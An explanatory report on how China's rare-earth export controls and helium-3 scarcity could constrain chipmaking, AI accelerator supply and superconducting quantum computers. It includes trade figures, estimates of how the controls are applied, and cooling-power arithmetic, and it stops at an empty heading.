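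Chipmaking would be a small customer for rare-earth magnets even on generous assumptions. If each lithography machine contained 100 kilograms of magnets, 500 new machines a year would need 50 tonnes. Shin-Etsu alone can make about 3,400 tonnes a year in Japan and Vietnam, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions*. Equipment makers could outbid carmakers for such a small share, as chipmakers outbid other helium users. But a magnet maker would need time to produce the right shapes.

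Hard drives need more in total. Data centres use them to store data that they don't need to read instantly. In each drive, a small magnetic motor swings the arm that holds the reading heads. Assuming 10 grams of magnet per drive, 100 million drives would need 1,000 tonnes. Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains* lists dysprosium as a material for hard-drive heads, probably meaning the magnets that move them. Flash storage contains no such magnets, but it costs more per unit of data, and its makers were already struggling to meet demand in 2026.

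Japan is the largest magnet maker outside China, according to Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026), and it has had great trouble buying dysprosium and terbium. It imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, 82% less than two years earlier. The price-reporting agency Argus estimated in August that Japanese manufacturers could secure only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed. Argus expected the shortage to last until at least 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Japan faces heavy rare earth shortage as China curbs supply* (2026).

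In response, the magnet maker Proterial is increasing production of magnets that contain no dysprosium or terbium. Shin-Etsu plans a new rare-earth plant in Fukui (Wang, 2026, *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs*). Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but are several times weaker, so they suit a cooling fan better than a wafer stage.

Chinese exports of rare earths and related products to the Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, rose by 121%, while those to Japan fell by 44%, according to figures cited by TrendForce. TrendForce also mentions speculation that China is protecting its trade in chipmaking equipment. The figures alone don't establish this, because much of Europe's trade enters through Rotterdam and some of the extra material may have gone on to Germany or France.

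### Polishing material runs out before magnets matter

Suppose a fab makes 100,000 wafers a month and plans to add capacity for another 2,000 every month. The fab and its suppliers have three months' stock of cerium oxide, and the makers of its machines have three months' stock of magnets. A six-month cutoff of cerium oxide would affect the fab very differently from a six-month cutoff of magnets.

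In the cerium case, the slurry runs out after three months. Wafers can no longer go through the steps that need it, and the fab loses three months of production, or 300,000 wafers. Wafers that have already passed those steps still become chips, so sales might not fall for another month or two.

In the magnet case, all the fab's existing machines keep running. The machine makers run out of magnets after three months and cannot fit motors for the next three. If final assembly, shipping and installation take six months, the first missing machine would have started work in month 9. The gap then grows until month 12, when the fab is making 6,000 fewer wafers a month than planned. Even if the machine makers never catch up, the fab loses 72,000 wafers a year from then on and takes more than four years to lose as many as in the cerium case.

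A two-month cutoff would not harm the fab in either case. A long magnet shortage would hurt AI more than slower-growing industries, because many of the accelerators planned for future years depend on machines that nobody has built yet.

Fabs need yttrium to recoat worn parts, and machine makers need it for new chambers, so a long shortage could both reduce current output and delay expansion.

### Lasers, optical fibre and capacitors

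Chipmakers use lasers with ytterbium or neodymium in their glass or crystal to cut wafers into chips and mark them. Each laser contains little of either element and works for years. The lasers that provide light for the most important lithography machines do not rely on rare earths. The main laser in an EUV light source uses carbon dioxide, and the lasers in many deep-ultraviolet machines use argon and fluorine.

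Erbium is used to amplify signals in long optical fibres. The signals fade as they travel, so network operators send them through a few metres of fibre whose core contains erbium. A second laser gives the erbium atoms energy, which they release as light that matches the signal. By 6 August 2026, erbium prices in Europe had risen 50% since early June. TrendForce linked the rise to AI infrastructure and to buyers who feared tighter Chinese controls.

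Each amplifier contains very little erbium. Twenty metres of fibre with a core 4 micrometres wide contains about half a milligram of core glass. If 0.1% of that is erbium, the amplifier holds less than a millionth of a gram. Even if manufacturing wasted 99.9% of the erbium, a kilogram would be enough for more than a million amplifiers. Erbium oxide averaged $46 per kilogram in 2025 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). The short links inside a data centre do not normally need these amplifiers, though some of their lasers use small rare-earth garnet crystals to block reflected light. Reliable figures for those crystals are hard to find.

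Capacitors smooth the electricity that reaches a chip, and a server contains thousands of them. Many have a ceramic layer with a little dysprosium or another rare earth, which helps the layer withstand voltage and heat for years. If a server had 20,000 capacitors weighing 5 milligrams each, and 1% of their weight was dysprosium oxide, it would contain 1 gram of the oxide. At 20 times the Chinese price, the difference 王 reports for dysprosium, that gram would cost about $5. Supply matters more than cost here too. TDK, which makes capacitors and other components, said in February 2026 that materials had become extremely difficult to buy, but that it was maintaining production from its stocks (Reuters, *Japan’s TDK says affected by China rare earth curbs, making diversification push*, 2026).

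### Scandium, lanthanum and the power supply

Some rare earths are used in the chips themselves. Advanced transistors can contain a layer only a few atoms thick that includes lanthanum, and lanthanum oxide costs about $1 per kilogram. Scandium improves the filters that let a phone pick out one radio frequency.

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, warned in a February 2026 Reuters report, carried by Taipei Times, that American chipmakers were running low on scandium and that their stocks would probably last months. He also said that no working sources existed outside China, which is too strong. Johnston (2026) estimates in *Scandium* that Japan supplied 89% of American scandium oxide imports from 2021 to 2024, using raw material from the Philippines, and mentions another producer in Canada. The world produced about 80 tonnes in 2025 and consumed about 60, so the problem is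 access to particular supplies. A shortage would mostly hurt phones and base stations, which use scandium in radio filters that AI accelerators don't need.

A shortage could instead affect data centres through their power supply. Gas turbines need yttrium in the coatings that shield their blades from heat, and some fuel cells contain scandium. The turbine makers Mitsubishi Heavy and Siemens Energy told Jackson and colleagues in November 2025 that the controls had not disrupted them. But turbine and jet-engine makers compete with chip-equipment makers for the same yttrium, and they can also afford to pay a very high price.

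### Why China's share of mining understates its position

Johnston estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, or 69%. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes, Australia 29,000 and Myanmar 22,000. Fabs and magnet makers cannot use ore, so although other countries mined nearly a third of the world's rare earths, they could not necessarily supply a third of its needs.

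A plant dissolves the concentrated ore in acid, then mixes the solution with an oily solvent that picks up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. One round barely separates them, so the plant repeats the process through hundreds of tanks until it has nearly pure oxides. Another plant turns the oxides into metals. To make magnets, a factory melts neodymium with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to powder, lines up the grains in a magnetic field, and presses and heats them into a solid block. Coating firms need yttrium as a very pure oxide, so it skips the metal stage.

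China has a larger share of the later stages of rare-earth production than of mining. The shares below for magnet metals and magnets come from the International Energy Agency and the US Department of Energy, and the figure for heavy rare earths is an estimate by the consultancy CRU that 王 cites. The heavy rare earths are the elements from terbium to lutetium, plus yttrium, which behaves like them. The light ones include cerium and neodymium.

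| Stage | China's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 69% (2025) | All rare earths |
| Separation | About 91% (2024) | Magnet rare earths, mostly light |
| Separation | About 99% (2026) | Heavy rare earths |
| Metal making | About 90% (2020) | Magnet rare earths |
| Magnet making | About 94% (2024) | Neodymium magnets |

The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025 but produced only 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals. More processing capacity also can't supply elements that the ore lacks. Yttrium makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass, the main American mine. If all 51,000 tonnes had come from there, they would have contained about 61 tonnes of yttrium, a fifth of what the country used that year.

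Johnston estimates that Myanmar produced a significant share of the world's yttrium in 2025, but companies have long sent its ore to China for separation. A new mine in a friendly country would not by itself end a magnet maker's dependence on China. If a magnet design calls for 2% dysprosium, a factory cannot make it without dysprosium, however much Australian neodymium it has. S&P Global quotes David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue, who expected shortages of heavy rare-earth products outside China throughout 2026 and 2027 while other suppliers built their plants.

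## What can China's rare-earth export controls withhold from chipmakers?

China can refuse or delay shipments of seven rare earths, including yttrium, used in coatings inside etching machines, and dysprosium and terbium, used in heat-resistant magnets. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls that would also cover some goods made in other countries, but it suspended them a month later, before most had taken effect.

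### The April 2025 licences

Since April 2025, companies have needed a licence from China's Ministry of Commerce to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium. The requirement also covers these elements' compounds, alloys and mixtures, according to Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets, are not on the list, but a neodymium magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium needs a licence.

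These "dual-use" controls apply to goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide on a licence application. Applicants must name the final user, which caused trouble for American chipmakers that had been buying scandium through suppliers in other countries. Taipei Times reports that these chipmakers waited months for new licences and asked the US government for help.

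Even a licence does not guarantee delivery. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers with licences hesitate to ship because a buyer might resell the material to a restricted user. Before the controls, China sent the United States an average of about 42 tonnes of yttrium products a month. It sent about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July.

### The October 2025 rules

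On 9 October 2025 the ministry issued six announcements. One added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the licence list, and others covered rare-earth processing equipment, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds. Announcement 61 went furthest by requiring foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some trade between countries other than China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long applied similar rules to chips.

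According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, a foreign company would need a licence to export any of the following:

1. Listed rare-earth materials that originally came from China. This part took effect at once.
2. Foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets in which listed Chinese materials make up at least 0.1% of the value. (A sputtering target is a block of material from which a machine knocks atoms onto a wafer to form a film.) This part was due to start on 1 December 2025.
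3. Listed materials and goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, also from 1 December.

The ministry would normally refuse applications for military users and for companies on its control and watch lists, along with any firm that a listed company owned by 50% or more. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) describes a separate policy for advanced chips. The ministry would decide case by case if the goods were for:

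- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more;
- making the production equipment, test equipment or materials for those chips;
- developing AI with potential military applications.

The 14-nanometre limit covers all leading AI accelerators, and the 256-layer limit refers to flash memory. High-bandwidth memory has far fewer layers, so it seems to fall outside the limit, although its makers use many of the same machines. The third category could cover almost any capable AI model, since most have some potential military use. Case-by-case review would let officials approve one chipmaker's order and hold up another's without banning exports outright.

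### How the 0.1% test works

Suppose a Japanese supplier ships a motor for a lithography machine to the Netherlands. The motor is worth $100,000, so the threshold is $100. Its neodymium magnets weigh 10 kilograms and contain 0.2 kilograms (2%) of dysprosium, all from China. Neodymium does not count towards the threshold because it is not among the 13 listed materials.

Dysprosium costs roughly $250 per kilogram in China. At that price, the dysprosium in the motor would be worth $50 and the motor would be exempt. The price outside China is about 20 times as high, so the same dysprosium would be worth $1,000, or 1% of the motor's value, and the supplier would need a licence. China's controls have helped create this price gap, so they could push goods over the threshold even if the goods' contents stay the same.

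The table adds two other products, with invented values and quantities.

| Product | Value | Listed or related material | Share at Chinese price | Share at price outside China | Licence under the 0.1% test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor for a wafer stage | $100,000 | 0.2 kg dysprosium | 0.05% | 1% | Depends on which price counts |
| Coated ring for an etching machine | $20,000 | 0.2 kg yttrium oxide | 0.01% | 1.2% | Probably not, because it is neither a magnet nor a target |
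| Complete EUV machine | $200 million | 2 kg dysprosium | Under 0.001% | 0.005% | No, because the share is too small |

White & Case mentions only magnet materials and targets, but Mayer Brown also includes parts and assemblies that contain them, so the motor is covered only on Mayer Brown's broader reading. Mayer Brown also expects companies to apply the test to each item that can be used on its own, so a spare motor might need a licence even though the machine it fits would not.

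The rule would therefore affect ASML mainly through its suppliers and spare parts, and would do less to stop a finished machine from reaching TSMC. The April licences matter more for yttrium coatings because they can stop the powder from leaving China.

### Which controls are in force?

China has suspended only some of its controls. The table shows their status in early December 2026, along with the American rule in the same dispute.

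| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
| China's October 2025 rules, including Announcement 61 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
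| The US rule on affiliates of listed companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October rules were due to return on 10 November 2026, but on 9 November the ministry extended their suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes the extended suspension for those 16 US organisations as part of the same trade talks. Exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply them.

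A separate notice from 2024 covers gallium and germanium. Gallium compounds go into power converters and the lasers of optical links, and germanium goes into optical fibre and some fast transistors. Accelerators are silicon chips, so a shortage of either metal would more likely affect the equipment around them. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China first suspended the notice's ban for a year in November 2025, then added two months.

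Suspending a ban doesn't necessarily restore normal trade. A year after China suspended the ban on gallium, the metal still cost 12 times as much outside China as inside, according to 王's figures. One likely reason is that exporters still need ordinary licences.

### What have the controls cost so far?

Trade figures show large losses of yttrium and a much smaller fall in magnets.

| Exports from China | Before | After | Change |
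|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium products to the United States, eight months before and after the April 2025 controls | 333 tonnes | 17 tonnes | −95% |
| Rare-earth magnets to the United States, August 2025 and August 2026 | about 590 tonnes | 512 tonnes | −13% |

The magnet figures come from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which also reports a 20% fall from July to August. A single month can be misleading, but the contrast with yttrium fits Sanderson's findings for 2025. China's magnet exports were barely affected that year, while its exports of heavy rare-earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. Sanderson argues that China wants to sell finished magnets, which are worth more, and to keep the materials that foreign magnet makers would need to compete.

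This policy puts coatings at more risk than the motors in chipmaking machines. An equipment maker can often buy a Chinese magnet, but a coating company needs the yttrium oxide itself. Yttrium exports to the United States also fell more sharply than exports to the rest of the world, which were down only about 30% when TechSpot's *The world is running out of yttrium* appeared. Traders feared that sending yttrium on to the United States from other countries would provoke more restrictions.

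Some companies outside chipmaking have lost a lot of revenue. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by 王, a large American company with military and civilian businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue a month because it could not get a Chinese licence. The White House had to intervene. In Sanderson's interviews with British companies, which were not a representative sample, the main problem in 2025 was late deliveries rather than a complete halt in supplies.

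There is still no public evidence that the controls have reduced chip output. In October 2025, CTech's *ASML warns of delays as China restricts rare earth exports* cited a Bloomberg report that ASML expected shipments to be several weeks late, which was a warning rather than a recorded loss. Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* then quoted ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, as saying that the company had enough materials for "the next couple of months". China suspended the 0.1% rule before it took effect, so neither statement shows how much damage the rule would do.

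A two-month stock would roughly cover the wait for one licence decision, but not a refusal. Dassen told Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters that ASML also had alternatives but was more worried about the next three years.

An American official told Reuters that China was deliberately targeting the chip industry, according to Taipei Times. The delays to scandium licences fit this claim, but the yttrium shortage also hurts makers of jet engines and gas turbines. China may simply be refusing materials to users it cannot check, or holding them back to gain leverage over the United States as a whole.

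### How the controls became part of a bargain over chips

At the end of September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm. Under this affiliates rule, an American supplier needed a licence to sell such a company anything its listed owner could not buy freely. China's ministry said the rule affected thousands of companies. Within two weeks, China issued Announcement 61, which contained its own version of the 50% rule. President Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

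Both sides retreated that November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027, the day China's suspension also ends. The document does not mention rare earths, but the matching dates leave little doubt that the two governments are trading suspensions.

The affiliates rule matters most for chipmaking machines, parts and software, because the most advanced accelerators already need a licence to be exported to China, regardless of who owns the buyer. While the rule is suspended, Chinese chipmakers' unlisted subsidiaries can buy more equipment, which could help China make more of its own AI chips.

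Governments can also bargain over accelerators directly. In April 2025, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market, to China. It agreed in July to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that this was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the concession led to fewer sales than it might have.

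A deal that trades accelerators for rare earths could slow some AI companies and speed up others without any shortage in a fab. Suppose chipmakers produce a million accelerators in a quarter, and the United States licenses 100,000 of them for China in exchange for yttrium. If buyers elsewhere wanted all million, they now get 10% fewer. This hurts them as much as a 10% drop in production would, but the world's total compute is unchanged and Chinese AI companies have more of it.

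The United States has tightened its chip controls despite the bargaining. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November, ten days after the suspensions were extended. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips that they use to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. If the rule works, accelerators that would have served Chinese customers will become available to others.

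According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led trade talks with China, so the negotiators presumably knew that the rule might provoke a response. 王 reports that in a call on 6 November, the American side asked for more rare earths and the Chinese side raised recent American restrictions. China had not ended its suspension of the October rules by 1 December, when Global Rift published its account, but it can let them return in January without announcing anything new.

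### Stockpiles, new suppliers and weaker dependence

A company's quickest protection is a stockpile built before a shortage. Suppose a fab with 1,000 etching chambers uses 3 kilograms of yttrium oxide a year to recoat each one. It would need 3 tonnes a year, which would cost about $27,000 at the Chinese price and $3.5 million at the price outside China. A large chipmaker could afford several years' supply even at the higher price, but it would struggle to find that much for sale. Ramón Barúa, head of the rare-earth company Aclara, thinks the yttrium now trading outside China probably left before the controls began.

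Sanderson suggests that the British government consider a stockpile, with public or market support. Export licences make it harder to stockpile the controlled elements, because an order far larger than the named user normally needs would stand out. Companies can stockpile neodymium and cerium more easily as long as China leaves both off its control list.

New mines help only if their ore contains the right elements and a plant can separate them. According to Sanderson, a tonne of rare earths from bastnaesite, the main mineral at Mountain Pass in California, typically contains about 300 grams of dysprosium, while a tonne from monazite contains 6 kilograms. The magnet metals account for more than 90% of the value of rare-earth compounds, so mining companies have little reason to open a mine for yttrium alone.

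These are some of the main projects outside China:

| Project | What it adds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium for Japan | The trading company Sojitz began importing them in October 2025 |
| Lynas expansion, Malaysia | More medium and heavy rare earths, later including yttrium | Second half of 2027 at the earliest; yttrium by 2028 |
| USA Rare Earth, Brazil | Rare-earth material from the Serra Verde mine | Commercial shipments began in November 2026 |
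| Solvay, France | Separation of Brazilian material that contains yttrium | First material due in 2028 |
| MP Materials, United States | Magnets, with total capacity planned to reach 10,000 tonnes a year | New factory due to start in 2028 |

In July 2025, MP Materials agreed with the US Department of Defense to expand its magnet production capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. That would more than cover direct US imports from China, which would total about 6,100 tonnes a year at August's rate. But making 10,000 tonnes of magnets with 2% dysprosium would take 200 tonnes of dysprosium. If all 51,000 tonnes of rare earths mined in the United States in 2025 had come from bastnaesite, they would have contained only about 15 tonnes of it. The factory would have to get heavy rare earths from elsewhere or make mostly magnets without them.

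Magnet makers can use less dysprosium by placing it only around the edges of a magnet's tiny grains, where heat first weakens the magnetism. This can cut the amount needed by half or more, but Japan's imports in the first half of 2026 were 82% below their level two years earlier. To make the same quantity of magnets from those imports alone, Japanese companies would have to cut the typical dysprosium content from 3% to about 0.5%. Chinese companies are also trying to use less, but Sanderson warns that some uses may have physical limits.

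Recycling helps more with neodymium than with the controlled elements. Recovering every magnet from 100 million hard drives would yield only about 300 tonnes of rare earths. Drives run fairly cool, so their magnets need little dysprosium, and they contain no yttrium. The powder that misses the part during spraying may be a better source for coatings. If two-thirds of the powder misses and a company can reuse half of that, it needs a third less new powder. The company would first have to remove any contamination, since impurities in a coating can ruin chips.

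### How long will China's leverage last?

Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects the United States to depend on China for rare earths well into the 2030s, even as it quickly builds its own mines and processing plants. Japan's experience supports this forecast. After a dispute with China, Japan's Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011, but its first imports of dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia arrived 14 years later.

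Sanderson expects China to keep the April licences even if it settles its trade dispute with the United States, because the government learns from them who uses the materials. The boundary between civilian and military uses is unclear, so officials have wide discretion to approve some orders and delay others. This lets them adjust the pressure without announcing a ban.

But using the controls also weakens them. Sanderson finds that the 2025 controls, and further restrictions on Japan in January 2026, have sped up the search for other suppliers. Governments can protect those suppliers from falling prices if China exports more. The US Department of Defense, for example, guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. China also depends on Myanmar, the world's largest source of heavy rare earths.

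China would also hurt its own chipmakers if it cut off all rare-earth exports to equipment makers. Chinese customers accounted for 42% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to Sterling and Vifflin. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, but they rely on ASML's older lithography machines and on Japanese equipment with yttrium coatings. Delaying only some shipments lets China pressure foreign governments while it keeps buying this equipment.

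Chipmakers will probably face the most pressure before the main yttrium projects open in 2028. If those projects are late, coating companies will have to rely for another year on Chinese licences, shrinking stocks and whatever yttrium they can outbid jet-engine makers for. If the projects open on time, even a few hundred tonnes a year could protect chipmakers well, because chipmakers need so little yttrium.

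## Why do superconducting quantum computers need helium-3, and is there enough?

Superconducting qubits have to be kept within about two hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. Only refrigerators that use helium-3 have so far removed enough heat at that temperature to run a large quantum computer. The world probably produces enough helium-3 for the refrigerators that companies build now. It would not have enough for several computers with a million qubits each unless engineers greatly reduce the amount needed per qubit.

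### Why the qubits have to be so cold

Physicists measure such temperatures in kelvin (K) above absolute zero, or in millikelvin (mK), thousandths of a kelvin. A typical superconducting qubit moves from state 0 to state 1 when it absorbs microwave energy at a frequency of about 5 gigahertz. Heat can supply the same energy and put the qubit in the wrong state. At T kelvin, the chance of finding an idle qubit in state 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(0.24/T)).

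| Temperature | Simplest refrigerator that reaches it | Chance that heat has put the qubit in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 K | Pumped helium-4 | 44% |
| 300 mK | Pumped helium-3 | 31% |
| 20 mK | Dilution refrigerator | 0.0006% |

A pumped refrigerator lowers the pressure above liquid helium so that some of the liquid evaporates, which cools the rest. This stops working once the liquid is so cold that hardly any atoms evaporate. Helium-3 evaporates more easily than helium-4, so it gets colder, but still not nearly cold enough for superconducting quantum computers.

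### How a dilution refrigerator works

*Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (2026), a review of cooling methods, describes the following process:

1. **Precooling.** A mechanical cooler called a pulse tube cools the machine to about 4 K. It moves heat by making helium-4 gas flow back and forth in a sealed tube.
2. **Separation.** The machine liquefies a mixture of helium-3 and helium-4 and cools it further. Below about 0.87 K the liquid splits into two layers. The top layer is almost pure helium-3 at the lowest temperatures, while the bottom layer is mostly helium-4 with about 6.5% helium-3 dissolved in it.
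3. **Cooling.** As a pump draws helium-3 out of the bottom layer, more atoms cross from the top layer to replace it. Crossing takes energy, which the atoms absorb as heat from their surroundings, including the metal plate that holds the quantum chip.
4. **Recirculation.** A tube connects the bottom layer to a warmer chamber, the still. Helium-3 evaporates there far more readily than helium-4, so the pump removes mostly helium-3. The machine liquefies this gas again and returns it to the top layer.

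The bottom layer can hold about 6.5% helium-3 however cold it gets, so helium-3 atoms can keep crossing into it at temperatures close to absolute zero. In practice, most machines get no colder than about 10 mK. Helium-4 can't replace helium-3, because without helium-3 there would be only one layer, with no boundary for atoms to cross.

Dilution refrigerators also need a little rare-earth metal. Below about 20 K, ordinary metals hold too little heat for a pulse-tube cooler to work well, so all modern pulse-tube coolers contain rare-earth compounds, often of holmium or erbium. China's October 2025 rules, now suspended, cover both elements, but the material lasts as long as the cooler does.

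### How much heat it can remove

The ideal cooling power of a dilution refrigerator, in watts, is

84 × n × T²

where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second and T is the temperature in kelvin. The 84 is the difference between two measured values. A mole of helium-3 carries about 95T² joules in the bottom layer and 11T² in the top layer, and it has to absorb the difference when it crosses.

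| Temperature | Ideal cooling power at 1 millimole per second |
|---|---|
| 100 mK | 840 microwatts |
| 50 mK | 210 microwatts |
| 20 mK | 34 microwatts |
| 10 mK | 8 microwatts |

Real machines do slightly worse because the returning helium-3 is warmer than the coldest chamber. If it arrives at 30 mK when the chamber is at 20 mK, the cooling power falls from 34 to 28 microwatts. Large commercial refrigerators provide 20 to 30 microwatts at 20 mK, according to *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues, 2025).

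Every wire that connects a qubit to the outside brings in some heat, so more qubits need more cooling. Engineers can't get enough cooling just by pumping the helium-3 faster, because a faster flow needs larger heat exchangers between the incoming and outgoing helium, which soon become impractically big, as *A large millikelvin platform at Fermilab for quantum computing applications* (2021) explains. Builders therefore put several dilution units in one machine, each with its own helium-3. Bluefors, the Finnish market leader, puts three in its KIDE model, and Fermilab's Colossus has ten, according to *Revisiting Thermal Scalability for Large-Scale Superconducting Quantum Systems* (2026).

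Croot and colleagues, who include engineers from IBM and Bluefors, report that IBM has shown a 1,000-qubit system to be possible with about 25 qubits per litre of helium-3. (All litres of helium-3 here are litres of gas at ordinary pressure.) At that ratio:

- 1,000 qubits need 40 litres, or two dilution units.
- 100,000 qubits need 4,000 litres, a tenth of the world's yearly output.
- 1 million qubits need 40,000 litres, a full year's output.

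The last case matters because breaking common encryption would take about a million qubits, according to the review of cooling methods. Today's superconducting processors have about a thousand at most.

Engineers could somewhat improve the ratio of qubits to helium-3. Better wiring would bring in less heat, and running the qubits at 30 mK would make each unit's cooling power 2.25 times as large, though the chance of a heat-induced error would rise to about 0.03%. If such changes brought the ratio to 250 qubits per litre, a million-qubit computer would need 4,000 litres of helium-3.

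### Where helium-3 comes from

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5% of any stock decays into helium-3 each year. A kilogram of tritium contains about 332 moles, of which 18 decay in the first year. A mole of gas fills 22.4 litres at 0 °C, so the kilogram yields roughly 400 litres of helium-3 that year. A higher price cannot speed up the decay, so a producer can only collect helium-3 that has already formed or obtain more tritium and wait.

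Goodin estimates that most of the world's 40,000 litres of helium-3 a year come from Canada, Russia and the United States. Producing that much by decay alone would take about 100 kilograms of tritium. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (CNL, 2025) estimates that there are only about 30 kilograms of civilian tritium, so most of the helium-3 must come from weapons programmes or from gas that built up in earlier years.

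Supply estimates vary widely. PostQuantum's *Helium-3 and Quantum Computing’s Coldest Problem*, an article on a consultancy's blog, cites supply of 22,000 to 30,000 litres a year and demand of 40,000 to 60,000. It also says that Western buyers have been unable to get Russian helium-3 since 2022. With Goodin's higher supply figure, the gap would be between zero and 20,000 litres. Sellers could cover a gap from old stocks for a while, and Croot and colleagues describe one Canadian source as a temporary buffer.

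The US government sells its helium-3 through the Department of Energy (DOE). The DOE Isotope Program's *Supply and Demand of Helium-3 (He-3)* says the department supplies thousands of litres a year and can meet important federal needs, now below 6,000 litres a year, for several decades. That assurance doesn't cover private quantum companies.

Officials may also be slow to notice a commercial shortage. Helium-3 was the Department of Energy's third most frequently shipped isotope from 2020 to 2025, with 583 shipments. But GAO's *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2026), an audit for Congress, finds that the department does not systematically assess demand for its isotopes. The department's 2027 budget request, *Isotope R&D and Production*, includes expanding the helium-3 inventory and researching new sources.

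### Prices and the shortage of 2008

Helium-3 became scarce once before. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States installed neutron detectors filled with helium-3 to catch smuggled nuclear material, and demand reached about 70,000 litres a year in 2008. The price rose from around $100 a litre to more than $2,000. According to Physics Today's *US government agencies work to minimize damage due to helium-3 shortfall*, suppliers refused or reduced orders from Oxford Instruments, then the largest maker of dilution refrigerators.

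Physics Today's *DOE begins rationing helium-3* reported that the government had begun rationing the gas, with first priority for uses that had no known substitute. Detector makers then switched to boron and lithium. Dilution refrigerators have no replacement gas, which would help their makers argue for priority if rationing returned.

Helium-3 now costs about $1,900 to $2,600 a litre in bulk, and more than $10,000 once purified for a dilution refrigerator, according to PostQuantum. At 25 qubits per litre, the helium-3 costs about $100 to $400 per qubit. Filling a 1,000-qubit machine would cost $100,000 to $400,000, which a quantum computing company could afford. A million-qubit machine would need up to $400 million of helium-3, if anyone could buy that much without raising the price.

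Neutron detectors, medical imaging and physics experiments still compete for the gas. Fusion companies compete for the tritium it comes from.

### How much do refrigerators need each year?

A dilution refrigerator uses the same helium-3 over and over. At 1 millimole per second, about 1.3 litres pass through the machine every minute, so a 40-litre charge goes round roughly every half hour. Over a year about 700,000 litres flow through, almost 18 times the world's output, yet the owner only has to replace what leaks. Yearly demand is therefore:

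new refrigerators × litres in each + litres in existing refrigerators × share lost

The table assumes that existing machines hold 60,000 litres of helium-3, which would be consistent with 3,000 machines holding 20 litres each, and that they lose 2% of it, or 1,200 litres, a year. The leakage rate and the numbers of new machines are invented, but the amounts per machine are realistic. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* gives 18 litres for a typical refrigerator, and PostQuantum gives about 40 for a large Bluefors model.

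| New refrigerators a year | Litres in each | To fill new machines | To replace leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| 500 | 30 | 15,000 | 1,200 | 16,200 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 1,200 | 41,200 |

Building more refrigerators adds far more to helium-3 demand than running existing ones for longer, which adds almost nothing. If factories stopped making refrigerators, demand would fall to the 1,200 litres a year needed to replace leaks. If they made 500 a year for ten years, the new machines would hold another 150,000 litres. Filling them would take 15,000 litres a year, and by the end of the decade replacing leaks from all machines would take 4,200 litres a year. Owners can reduce both amounts by recovering the gas when they service or scrap a machine.

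In a shortage, laboratories could therefore keep using the quantum computers they have, but companies would struggle to get enough helium-3 for new ones. Similarly, a magnet shortage would delay new chipmaking machines while existing fabs kept running.

### Sellers' forecasts look too high

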